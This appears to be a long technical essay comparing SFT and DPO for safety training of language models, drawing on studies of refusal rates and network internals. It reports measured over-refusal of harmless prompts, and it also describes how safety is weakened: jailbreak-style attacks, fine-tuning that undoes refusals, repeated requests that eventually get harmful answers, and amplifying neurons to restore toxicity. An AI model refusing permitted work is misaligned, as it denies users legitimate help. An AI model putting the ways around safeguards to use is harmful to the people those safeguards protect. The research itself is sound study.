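A safety-trained assistant can err by complying with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one (over-refusal). Trials of safety training have to report the rates of both errors, because it is easy to eliminate one by increasing the other. For example, a model that refuses everything never gives harmful help, but it also refuses every harmless request.

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, ran SFT on five models that can write Arabic, using only harmful prompts answered with refusals. Nothing in the data discouraged refusing, so the models learned to refuse harmless prompts too. Three of them were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 training steps of 32 examples each, and the other two within 30 steps.

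Preference pairs can teach a model both when to refuse and when to help. For a harmful request, the chosen answer refuses and the rejected one complies, while for a harmless request that sounds dangerous, the preference is reversed. *EVOREFUSE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a "dangerous" party cake recipe that could "explode" with flavour. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused, but it answered when the prompt said "bold" and "burst" instead. A pair built on the original prompt teaches the model not to refuse because of those words alone.

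SFT can also learn from the helpful answer in such a pair, but it discourages refusals less strongly as they become rare. DPO keeps discouraging them for longer, as it did with the chatbot's old name.

Refusal rates are only a rough measure of harm. Zbib and colleagues had people read 44 answers that did not effectively refuse harmful prompts. Of these, 25 were harmful, 9 mixed refusal with compliance, 6 were confused and 4 redirected the user to something safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that a small Llama model became less harmful during fine-tuning even as it complied with more requests.

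### The same prompts with both losses

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with either SFT or DPO on existing safety data plus 3,000 harmless prompts written to sound dangerous. GPT-4o wrote both a helpful answer and a refusal for each harmless prompt. The table gives the percentage of prompts that the model refused, as judged by a GPT classifier. JailBreakV contains disguised harmful requests.

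| Training | AdvBench (harmful) | HarmBench (harmful) | JailBreakV (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) | SGTest (harmless) | EvoRefuse-Test (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 95 | 60 | 10 | 15 | 66 |
| SFT, existing safety data only | 100 | 100 | 81 | 55 | 54 | 98 |
| SFT, with the harmless prompts | 99 | 96 | 74 | 7 | 9 | 25 |
| DPO, with the harmless prompts | 99 | 95 | 67 | 5 | 6 | 23 |

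DPO refused slightly fewer harmless prompts than SFT, but its refusal rate on disguised harmful prompts was also 7 points lower. On XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts, the difference was about five prompts. The choice of data had a far larger effect than the choice of method. Adding harmless prompts to the SFT data cut over-refusal on XSTest from 55% to 7%. EvoRefuse-Test is the least independent of the six tests, because the same method produced its prompts and the training prompts.

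The way refusals are counted also affects the comparison. A simpler check, which looks for standard refusal openings, gave refusal rates on HarmBench of 89% for the DPO model and 96% for the SFT model. The classifier gave 95% and 96%, so most of the gap in the simpler check came from DPO changing how the model words its refusals.

*Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (2026) found a much larger trade-off when comparing SFT and DPO on four models with equal-sized training sets. SFT blocked more harmful requests than DPO, but the SFT models also refused 13.6% to 66.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 3.6% to 10.8% for the DPO models.

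### Adding DPO after SFT

Zbib and colleagues also ran DPO on models already trained with SFT on a mixture of refusals and helpful answers. The DPO data contained 10,000 harmful prompts, with a refusal preferred over a harmful answer, and 10,000 harmless prompts, with a helpful answer preferred over a refusal. They tested the models on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts written by people.

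A model can improve on one error just by becoming more or less cautious about everything. To separate that from better discrimination, write $H$ for the share of harmful prompts it refuses and $B$ for the share of harmless ones, and compare the two in log-odds:

$$D = \log\frac{H}{1-H} - \log\frac{B}{1-B}$$

If training multiplies the odds of refusing by about the same factor on every prompt, both terms change by about the same amount and $D$ hardly changes. $D$ rises when the model gets better at distinguishing the two kinds of prompt. The table gives $B$ and $H$ as percentages, and the values of $D$ calculated from them.

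| Model | Before: B / H | After SFT: B / H | After DPO: B / H | D before | D after SFT | D after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 22.0 / 92.8 | 31.3 / 96.2 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 16.5 / 92.3 | 16.3 / 88.1 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.9 / 86.1 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 18.6 / 92.4 | 13.7 / 89.5 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

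SFT improved discrimination in all four models. DPO made Llama more cautious and the other three less cautious, and it lowered $D$ in two of them. In the larger Qwen model, DPO undid some of the extra caution without making the model better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. This is weak support for the idea that contrasting good and bad answers helps a model make that distinction.

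The comparison somewhat favours SFT. Zbib and colleagues tried several mixtures of refusals and helpful answers and kept the SFT run that refused the fewest harmless test prompts while still refusing about 90% of harmful ones. They searched a narrower range of options for DPO. DPO's results were also erratic. Two Llama DPO runs on another version of the preference pairs, set up to differ only in the order of the data, refused 29.5% and 74.8% of harmless prompts.

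DPO can also cause over-refusal, depending on how developers select preference pairs. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO with standard pair selection brought safety to 100%, but accuracy on the over-refusal test dropped as low as 51.8%.

After a successful round of SFT, there may be few harmful answers left for DPO to reject. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) built its preference pairs from answers sampled from a fine-tuned version of Apertus-8B-Instruct. Most harmful prompts produced no pair because the model never complied, and the developers chose not to add harmful answers from another model. Harmless prompts could still produce useful pairs of a helpful answer and an unnecessary refusal, so in such cases DPO mainly has over-refusal left to correct.

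### Cases where SFT is enough or better

SFT needs few refusals in its training data to make a model respond safely to most harmful prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which about 5% refusals was often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. Zbib and colleagues saw something similar with ALLaM. When they cut the share of refusals in its SFT data from 30% to 5%, the model's refusal rate fell from 28.1% to 17.7% on harmless prompts and from 94.7% to 92.4% on harmful ones. A developer can therefore use SFT alone to shift the balance between refusing harmless prompts and answering harmful ones.

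*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT with SFT followed by DPO in Hausa, a West African language. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either 3,000 translated examples that people had corrected, or those 3,000 plus 7,000 uncorrected ones. Gemini judged the answers to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. All scores run from 0 to 100.

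| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness on harmless prompts | Language quality of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 25.6 | 2.1 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 40.5 | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| The same SFT, then DPO | 11.0 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 24.5 | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| The same SFT, then DPO | 11.0 | 23.5 | 3.6 |

Every version, including the untrained model, refused 100% of the harmful prompts. The untrained model often failed to write a coherent answer in Hausa, so its score doesn't measure its safety.

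Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model how to refuse and DPO teaches it when to refuse. I'm not convinced by the claim about DPO, because after DPO the model trained on 3,000 examples was within 1.5 points of the untrained model on all three measures. DPO may have undone the SFT, or the DPO runs may have started from the wrong weights. The Hausa outputs should show which. Taken at face value, the results favour SFT on the larger dataset, which produced the best refusals and slightly more helpful answers, though it refused more harmless prompts than DPO.

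DPO failed more plainly in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which documents a small Brazilian Portuguese model. Its developers tried DPO three times, once with pairs that preferred a good refusal over the model's own harmful answer, but the model still complied with harmful requests. They then turned to SFT for safety. They think DPO failed because its margin compares two complete texts, whereas the model's behaviour depends on which first token it produces when it writes freely. The same problem arose with the chatbot that was still far more likely to call itself Llama than Athene after its margin had grown.

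### When both answers are refusals

Razin and colleagues reported the most striking failure, in which DPO training meant to increase refusals reduced them. They trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had some safety training. Each model wrote two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it was marked as preferred. If both answers got the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one.

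This is close to Rafailov's original method, but the models already refused so often that both answers in a pair were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. A trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop, since none of the pairs were included to make the models more helpful.

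Razin and colleagues attribute the models' shift from refusing towards helping to the similarity between the two answers in each preference pair. The reward model could have caused the shift by favouring refusals that sounded more helpful, but the results were similar when the researchers broke ties at random.

In the simple feature model, anything that two answers share drops out of the DPO update. When both answers are refusals, the update acts only on incidental differences, such as phrasing or length, and nothing keeps the model refusing as those features shift. In a network, lowering the probability of one refusal also lowers the probability of similar ones, including the chosen answer (the likelihood displacement described earlier), and some of the lost probability goes to answers that comply. Similarly, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely.

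To filter the data, Razin and colleagues scored every pair for how similarly the model represents its two answers. They used a length-corrected version of their CHES score so that the filter would not favour some lengths over others. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals mostly scored high, and pairs with one of each scored lower. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more.

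Filtering worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. DPO on the full set of prompts also worked when people labelled answers from a variety of models. Dropping every pair whose two answers get the same label might give most of the filter's benefit with less effort, but the experiment did not test that. It also had no SFT run on the chosen answers. Since most of those were refusals, SFT would probably have raised the refusal rate, which would mean that the rejected answers did harm in this case.

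### Unfamiliar prompts

Zbib and colleagues fine-tuned their five models on standard Arabic using SFT, then tested them on Arabic written in Latin letters. Every model refused more harmful prompts than before SFT, but none refused 90%, and three refused fewer than 55%. The larger Qwen model refused 92.4% of harmful prompts on the main test but only 43.3% on this one. Safety learned through SFT therefore carried over poorly to an unfamiliar script. They did not test the DPO versions this way, so the results don't show whether DPO would do better.

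A refusal and a harmful answer usually differ from the first word, so a model can lower much of the DPO loss by changing how its answers begin. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) found that DPO mainly changed the first few tokens, while SFT on augmented data changed later tokens more evenly. The SFT models were better at returning to a safe answer after a harmful beginning. But the SFT data had been augmented to teach this recovery, so the advantage may come from the data rather than the loss.

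DPO did not make models reliably refuse harmful requests that look innocent. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) applied DPO with 4,410 preference pairs to several small models and sampled repeated answers to such requests. The average refusal rate was 3.8 times the strict rate, so the models often refused a request on one attempt and complied on another.

That inconsistency matters because users can repeat a request. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one harmful answer. This is the pass@k calculation, with a harmful answer counted as a success. Raising the refusal rate from 80% to 95% is a large gain on a single attempt, but a persistent user still has a good chance of getting a harmful answer.

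### Later fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a released model on their own data, and this can undo its safety training even when the data is harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a Llama 3.1 model trained for safety with DPO complied with none of the harmful test requests. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instruction examples, it complied with 67.0% of them, and using 5,000 examples raised this only to 67.9%. The paper describes the same sudden loss in models whose safety training was SFT, and concludes that neither method protects against it.

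Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, argue that the content of a refusal affects how long the behaviour lasts. Safety-trained models tend to repeat stock phrases, and half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful prompts began with "I cannot provide information". They found that a model learns one fixed refusal as easily as one fixed, unrelated sentence, matching either almost perfectly within about 100 steps. They suspect that a phrase so loosely connected to the request is also easy to overwrite.

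The paper's alternative is an answer that explains what is wrong with the particular request and directs the user to a better option. The paper compares the two kinds of answer in SFT, then fine-tunes the models further. For harmful prompts, the table shows the percentage of answers that a judge rated harmful.

| Safety answers used in SFT | Qwen 2.5 7B: after safety training | After further fine-tuning | Mistral 7B: after safety training | After further fine-tuning |
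|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusals | 49.3 | 74.8 | 23.9 | 86.5 |
| Explanations specific to the request | 28.8 | 58.7 | 10.5 | 70.1 |

The models trained on explanations ended up safer, mostly because they started out safer. Further fine-tuning raised Qwen's harmful answers by 26 points after training on fixed refusals and by 30 points after training on explanations. Mistral's rose by 63 and 60 points, respectively. A third experiment fits the argument about durability better, with rises of 38 and 26 points. By the end of all three experiments, even the better-trained model gave harmful answers most of the time.

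Zhang and colleagues adapted the idea to DPO by sampling answers from the model itself and choosing ones that were both safe and helpful, which excludes curt refusals. They report that this also improved retention. Neither study compared SFT and DPO by training on the same safety data and then applying the same later fine-tuning, so I don't think there is good evidence that the effects of one method last longer.

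### What the labels reward

Over-refusal often occurs because certain words coincide with refusals in the training data. If most prompts that mention weapons or fraud have a refusal as the chosen answer, a model can learn to treat those words as cues to refuse, even when the request is harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models were more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled such cues. Adding harmless examples that contained the cues reduced over-refusal under several training methods.

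Preference labels can also weaken safety behaviour. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on people's votes between chatbot answers lowered refusals of harmful requests by 9.1 points on average. The drop was 6.8 points for a version trained on safety data late in pretraining. People voting on everyday chat mostly reward helpful answers, and these votes do nothing to preserve refusals. Training on Geng and colleagues' preference pairs, which were also unrelated to safety, made Tülu 3 easier to jailbreak.

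Agreement with the user can arise the same way. People like to hear that they are right, so answers that accept a user's mistake may win more comparisons than they should. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* makes the stronger claim in its title that the habit can spread through pairs unrelated to agreement.

Much of the evidence supports the view that all these faults lie in the data and not in DPO. The harmless prompts that Wu and colleagues added had a far larger effect than the switch from SFT to DPO. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) found that DPO on 5,406 filtered pairs worked better than DPO on the larger set they came from. In *More is Less* (2025), models trained on safety pairs they had written themselves were safer than models trained on pairs from other sources, perhaps because the self-written pairs contained fewer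 differences in style for DPO to learn.

But the loss determines how strongly a bias in the labels affects the model. Suppose the chosen answers agree with a user's mistake 60% of the time, while the rejected answers and the starting model do so 50% of the time. A model that fits the chosen answers perfectly with SFT will agree 60% of the time. With beta at 0.1, the formula Pan and colleagues used for the best DPO solution multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, so the model will agree 98% of the time. Real training stops well short of that solution but clearly moves in the same direction, so a slight bias that would be tolerable in SFT data can become a serious fault under DPO.

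### Small edits and judgement

Zhu lists safety among the small changes that suit DPO. That seems right for the wording and tone of refusals, and for plainly harmful requests that the model already recognises. It also seems right for over-refusal triggered by a few alarming words, since Llama answered the cake question once two words had changed. With either loss, a few thousand examples were enough for changes like these.

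Many refusals depend on telling harmful cases from harmless ones, which the model may already be able to do. Zbib and colleagues found that a single direction in each network's internal activity scored a harmful case above a harmless one 91% to 96% of the time. Where such a signal exists, training mainly has to connect it to the decision to refuse and set how cautious the model is.

In the models and settings that Zbib and colleagues tested, raising the target refusal rate for harmful prompts from 90% to 95% meant refusing another 8 to 23 of every 100 harmless prompts. This suggests that the models could not reliably distinguish the additional harmful prompts from harmless ones. These harder cases probably include requests whose harm depends on context or on the user's purpose, and requests in a language or script that the model reads poorly. A preference label identifies the right answer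 to one such request but does not show how to recognise the next one.

Before training, a developer can check whether a model's problem is behaviour or capability by giving it a clear description of what counts as harmful and asking it to sort a set of difficult requests. If the model sorts them well but still answers them wrongly, the problem is behaviour, and either SFT or DPO on carefully matched prompts may fix it. If the model sorts them badly, adding refusals to the training data will mostly make it more cautious.

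## What changes inside the network

A model that stops writing toxic text may have lost the ability to write it or may only have stopped using it. It is hard to tell which from test scores, so some researchers compare the network itself before and after training.

### How researchers compare two versions of a network

Each layer of a language model reads a hidden vector, the network's running summary of the text so far, and adds something to it. Much of what a layer adds comes from thousands of neurons. In simplified form, their total contribution is

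$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot h)$$

Neuron $i$ compares the hidden vector $h$ with its key vector $k_i$, and the function $f$ turns the result into an activation $m_i$, which is how strongly the neuron fires. The neuron then adds its value vector $v_i$, multiplied by $m_i$, to the layer's output. The key and value vectors are weights, so they stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every word.

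Subtracting the old weights from the new ones shows where training changed the network, but not what the changes do. Running the same prompts through both versions shows which neurons fire differently. To interpret those differences, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property such as toxicity from the hidden vector. The probe's weights form a direction, and a hidden vector that points further along it gets a higher toxicity score.

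A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so interventions give better evidence of what it uses. Researchers can subtract the probe's direction from the hidden vector while the model writes, or set a component's output to zero. In activation patching, they copy the activations of some neurons from the trained model into the untrained one. If that reproduces a tenth of training's effect, those neurons account for roughly a tenth of it.

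### Toxic neurons that survive DPO

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used these methods on GPT-2 medium, a small and now very old model. They trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments labelled toxic or not, then looked for neurons whose value vectors pointed in the probe's direction. Many of these neurons made swear words or insults more likely when they fired. Subtracting just one of these value vectors from the last layer's hidden vector lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

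The researchers then trained the model with DPO to prefer harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences to toxic ones. Toxicity fell to 0.208, although the weights, including those of the toxic neurons, hardly changed. The toxic neurons fired less strongly because many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the hidden vector away from those neurons' key vectors.

Much of that shift came from tiny contributions by thousands of barely active neurons. In GPT-2, such neurons usually have slightly negative activations. DPO moved many of their value vectors slightly in the direction opposite to the shift. Multiplying these changes by a negative activation reversed their direction, so they added to the shift.

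Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the ability to write toxic text without removing it. To test this, they multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons in the DPO model by ten. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, about its level before DPO, with no loss of fluency.

This result is good evidence that the ability survived, but weaker evidence about how DPO had suppressed it, because making toxic neurons fire ten times as strongly could overwhelm almost any kind of suppression. The result also suggests that the bypass was incomplete. In the formula above, multiplying a key vector by ten can't switch on a neuron whose product $k_i \cdot h$ is negative, so the toxic neurons were probably still firing weakly on some words.

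### A more diffuse explanation

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) measured how much of DPO's effect on toxicity passes through the toxic neurons in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* They applied DPO to four models using the same preference pairs, then patched different sets of neurons in the original models. The table gives average toxicity scores, which come from a different classifier and so aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

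| Version of the model | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 256 most toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| All neurons that shifted away from toxicity patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Probe direction subtracted | 0.310 | 0.335 | 0.260 | 0.350 |

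Patching the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral and only about 3% in Llama and Gemma. The toxic-neuron explanation therefore works best for GPT-2, the model on which Lee's team developed it, but even there it leaves about three quarters of the effect unexplained.

Despite their differences, both teams found that the weights barely moved and that many small changes added up. Lee's team emphasised that the combined shift makes the toxic neurons less active, while Yang and colleagues found that most of the reduction in toxicity doesn't come through those neurons. Across the network, neurons whose value vectors point towards toxicity fire a little less, and neurons whose value vectors point away from it fire a little more. Between 52% and 58% of all neurons shifted in the direction that lowers toxicity and the rest shifted the other way, leaving a net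 reduction.

Patching all the neurons in the helpful half reproduced between 85% and 121% of DPO's effect. This is unsurprising, because the researchers selected neurons that had moved away from toxicity and left out the ones that worked against that shift. The result shows that the effect is spread widely, but it explains little about why those neurons moved.

The same team also reduced toxicity without DPO. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, each in the direction that should reduce toxicity. Toxicity fell at least as far as it had under DPO in all four models, although the text matched real Wikipedia continuations slightly less well.

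Both studies have the same weakness in their data. Lee's team produced the toxic half of each pair by steering GPT-2 with the toxicity probe, and Yang's team reused those pairs. The rejected texts therefore differed from the chosen ones along a direction the researchers had picked in advance. This may account for some of the neat movement along a single toxic direction, and DPO on ordinary human preferences could produce less orderly changes.

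Neither team ran SFT on the harmless continuations alone, so these experiments can't show that the bypass is specific to DPO. Lee and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study in which ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic tasks mainly changed the late layers. They suspect that DPO spreads its changes because it penalises drift from the reference model. But DPO also usually uses a very low learning rate, and their run stopped after about 6,000 pairs. SFT with a similarly low learning rate and as few examples might also leave the weights almost unchanged.

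### SFT and DPO on the same data

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, examined SFT and DPO in equal detail in a small artificial setting. Their main model has about three million parameters. Each input combines operations with a string of symbols, and the model has to apply one to the other. Some combinations count as unsafe, just as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". For those, the correct response is a null symbol, which stands for a refusal.

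SFT trained the model on the correct response to every input, safe or unsafe. DPO used the same responses as the chosen ones. Its rejected response was the null symbol on safe inputs and the forbidden output on unsafe ones. The SFT arm is therefore a control trained only on the chosen responses. A third method, unlearning, used the SFT loss minus a tenth of the loss on the rejected response, which directly lowers that response's probability.

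The researchers also built attacks modelled on jailbreaks. One combined a safe operation with an unsafe one, a second mixed safe and unsafe strings, and a third used an operation absent from safety training. These percentages are for the higher of two learning rates.

| Training | Safe inputs answered correctly | Unsafe inputs refused | Mixed operations: attack succeeds | Mixed strings: attack succeeds | Unfamiliar operation: attack succeeds |
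|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 99.9 | 99.8 | 88.1 | 100 | 100 |
| DPO | 98.6 | 99.6 | 31.5 | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| Unlearning | 99.8 | 99.9 | 27.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 |

SFT, DPO and unlearning performed almost equally well on ordinary inputs. DPO and unlearning resisted one attack much better than SFT, but were almost as vulnerable as SFT to the other two. Since unlearning did as well as DPO, the advantage seems to come from using rejected responses rather than from the DPO loss itself. This version of DPO gave the rejected response's log-ratio only a tenth of the weight it gave the chosen response's.

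On ordinary unsafe inputs, accuracy at producing the forbidden output was 51.6% after SFT, 11.8% after DPO and 5.0% after unlearning. The same models scored nearly 100% for giving the null symbol on unsafe inputs, so the two scores can't both describe the models' freely generated answers. The forbidden-output score is best read as a rough sign of how much of the forbidden ability remained easy to elicit.

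Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO and unlearning all changed the network in much the same way. The output of the weight changes was mostly in directions that the original weights hardly used, and it was far larger for unsafe inputs than for safe ones. As a result, the activations for safe and unsafe inputs separated into two clusters, which were further apart after DPO and unlearning than after SFT. Attacks succeeded because their activations resembled those of safe inputs, so the weight changes had little effect on them.

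Jain and colleagues then took the weight change that SFT had made and extended it in the same direction, without more training. The model became more resistant to jailbreaks and did as well as before on safe inputs. This suggests that SFT had moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough. In this setting, SFT and DPO differed more in the size of the change than in its kind.

It's unclear how much of this carries over to real assistants. Every refusal in the toy world is the same symbol, so unsafe inputs can easily collapse into one tight cluster. The team found similar clusters in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but it compared Meta's pretrained models with the released chat models, so the comparison can't separate the effects of SFT and DPO. Ren also analyses SFT and DPO within one framework, but mainly examines the probabilities of different answers.

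### Replacing DPO with a fixed vector

Some researchers propose that DPO does little more than add the same vector to the hidden vector on every prompt. The starting point is exact. A model scores each possible next token by multiplying the final hidden vector $h$ by that token's own vector, $e$. For a chosen token $c$ and a rejected token $r$,

$$\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x) = h \cdot (e_c - e_r)$$

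The most direct way to favour $c$ is therefore to move $h$ in the direction $e_c - e_r$. In the chatbot example, every pair contrasts "Athene" with "Llama", so they all push the final hidden vector the same way. With pairs of mathematical solutions, the tokens that differ change from pair to pair, so the formula gives no common direction.

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, describe an argument by Raina and colleagues that DPO's effect is roughly one fixed vector across examples. They note that this argument needs an extra approximation, which holds only for small changes. For longer answers, the argument's formula is exact only at the token where the two answers first differ. They also used the DPO loss to train small changes to the model's attention weights, whose effects depend on the prompt. The average shift matched a standard fixed direction better for some concepts than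 for others, so training with the DPO loss doesn't necessarily produce a fixed vector.

One way to test the idea is to freeze every weight and train only a vector $v$, which the model adds to its activations at one layer. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) uses one such method, BiPO. Its loss is the DPO loss, with the frozen model plus $v$ in place of the trained model and the frozen model alone as the reference. On average, half of the training steps subtract $v$ and swap the preferred and rejected responses, so the same vector can push the behaviour in either direction.

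In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues compared BiPO with released DPO models on two tasks. The first gave the model a passage that contradicted what it had learned in pretraining, and measured the percentage of outputs that contained the passage's answer. The second asked the model to summarise Reddit posts, and measured how often a judge preferred its summary to one written by a human.

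| Task and model | Before | DPO | BiPO vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the passage, Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 88.9 | 82.0 |
| Following the passage, Qwen2 7B | 39.3 | 79.3 | 84.9 |
| Summaries, GPT-J 6B | 44.4 | 62.1 | 51.9 |
| Summaries, LION-Llama-3 8B | 71.4 | 84.7 | 78.0 |

The vector worked well when the preference was one repeated choice between relying on the passage and relying on memory. On summaries, where a good answer depends on what the post contains, it achieved at most half of DPO's gain. The training data and computing were not matched, so the exact shares mean little, but the pattern is what we would expect from the formula. In Yang's toxicity experiments, subtracting the probe direction achieved 50% to 94% of DPO's reduction, even though that direction was not trained to imitate DPO.

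A fixed vector can be trained with either the SFT loss or a preference loss. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) trains one of each for refusal and adds both at the same layer. So if a vector can reproduce some of DPO's effect, we learn that the behaviour is simple to control, but perhaps little about how DPO differs from SFT.

*Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) computes a vector from the activations on chosen and rejected answers, without training. Zhang and colleagues report that this method matched or outperformed DPO in mathematical reasoning and programming. If that holds up, much of what DPO adds on such tests must already have been in the model, because a single vector is far too small to store new mathematics.

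*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) computes a vector of weight differences by running DPO on a set of preferences and again on the opposite preferences, then subtracting one model's weights from the other's. This vector is fixed and has one entry per model weight, but its effect on the hidden vector can vary from prompt to prompt, so it isn't evidence that DPO adds a constant shift to the activations.

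### Opposing effects that remain after DPO

Zhang and colleagues also tested how DPO changes the influence of a model's attention layers. (Attention is the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier words.) Using 300 of the questions with contradictory passages, they switched off each of the 32 attention layers in a Llama 3 8B model in turn. If switching off a layer shrank the preferred token's lead over the alternative, that layer had been supporting the preferred answer, and if the lead grew, the layer had been hindering it.

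For 283 of the 300 questions, at least one layer clearly helped and at least one clearly hindered. This fits the view that the model could already produce the preferred answer, but other parts of the network made the alternative more likely. In some cases, switching off a single attention head, a small part of a layer, reversed the answer.

DPO moved the average layer's effect by 1.0, on a scale where a change of 1 multiplies the odds between the two tokens by 2.7. On average, eight layers switched between helping and hindering. After DPO the layers helped overall, but 11 of the 32 still hindered, eight of them by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain.

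Switching off a layer to measure its effect also disturbs every layer after it, so the effects of separate layers don't add up to the model's behaviour, and a layer may appear to hinder only because of that disturbance. Conflict appeared in 289 of 300 summaries but only 28 of 300 film reviews, though the researchers used a different scale and threshold for each task. They did not repeat the analysis on a model given more SFT instead of DPO.

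### Small changes and new skills

DPO may often change only behaviour, but the small size of its changes to the network is a poor reason to think so. Small changes can have a large effect when thousands of them point the same way. In all four of Yang's models, changing just over half of the neurons' activations by 1% was enough to cut toxicity by more than half.

They can also make a task achievable. In the earlier example of a 2,000-token output, choosing each token slightly more reliably turned near-certain failure into occasional success. A single fixed vector could have that effect if one direction in the hidden vector makes careful steps more likely. The result would count as a capability gain, even though the model had learned no new fact or method.

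Large internal changes don't prove that a model has become more capable. In the failed Instella-MoE run, the top expert changed for more than half of the tokens, but the model only got worse.

Amplifying seven neurons brings the toxicity back, which shows that DPO didn't remove the model's ability to produce it. This bypass doesn't show whether training added a new ability, and there is no reason to expect detoxification to add one, since GPT-2 could already write harmless text. The bypass helps explain why later fine-tuning undoes safety training so easily.

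These studies of model internals cover toxicity, refusals, sentiment, summaries and trust in a passage. They support the first half of Zhu's rule, that DPO suits changes to what a model tends to do, but they don't show that SFT suits such changes less. None of them examines the internals of a model whose mathematics improved under DPO. Researchers could do this with Olmo 3's public checkpoints by patching activations from the DPO model into the SFT model, or by training a single vector with the DPO loss, and measuring how much of the gain on AIME problems each method reproduces. Running SFT on only the preferred responses from the DPO data would show whether it changes the same parts of the network.
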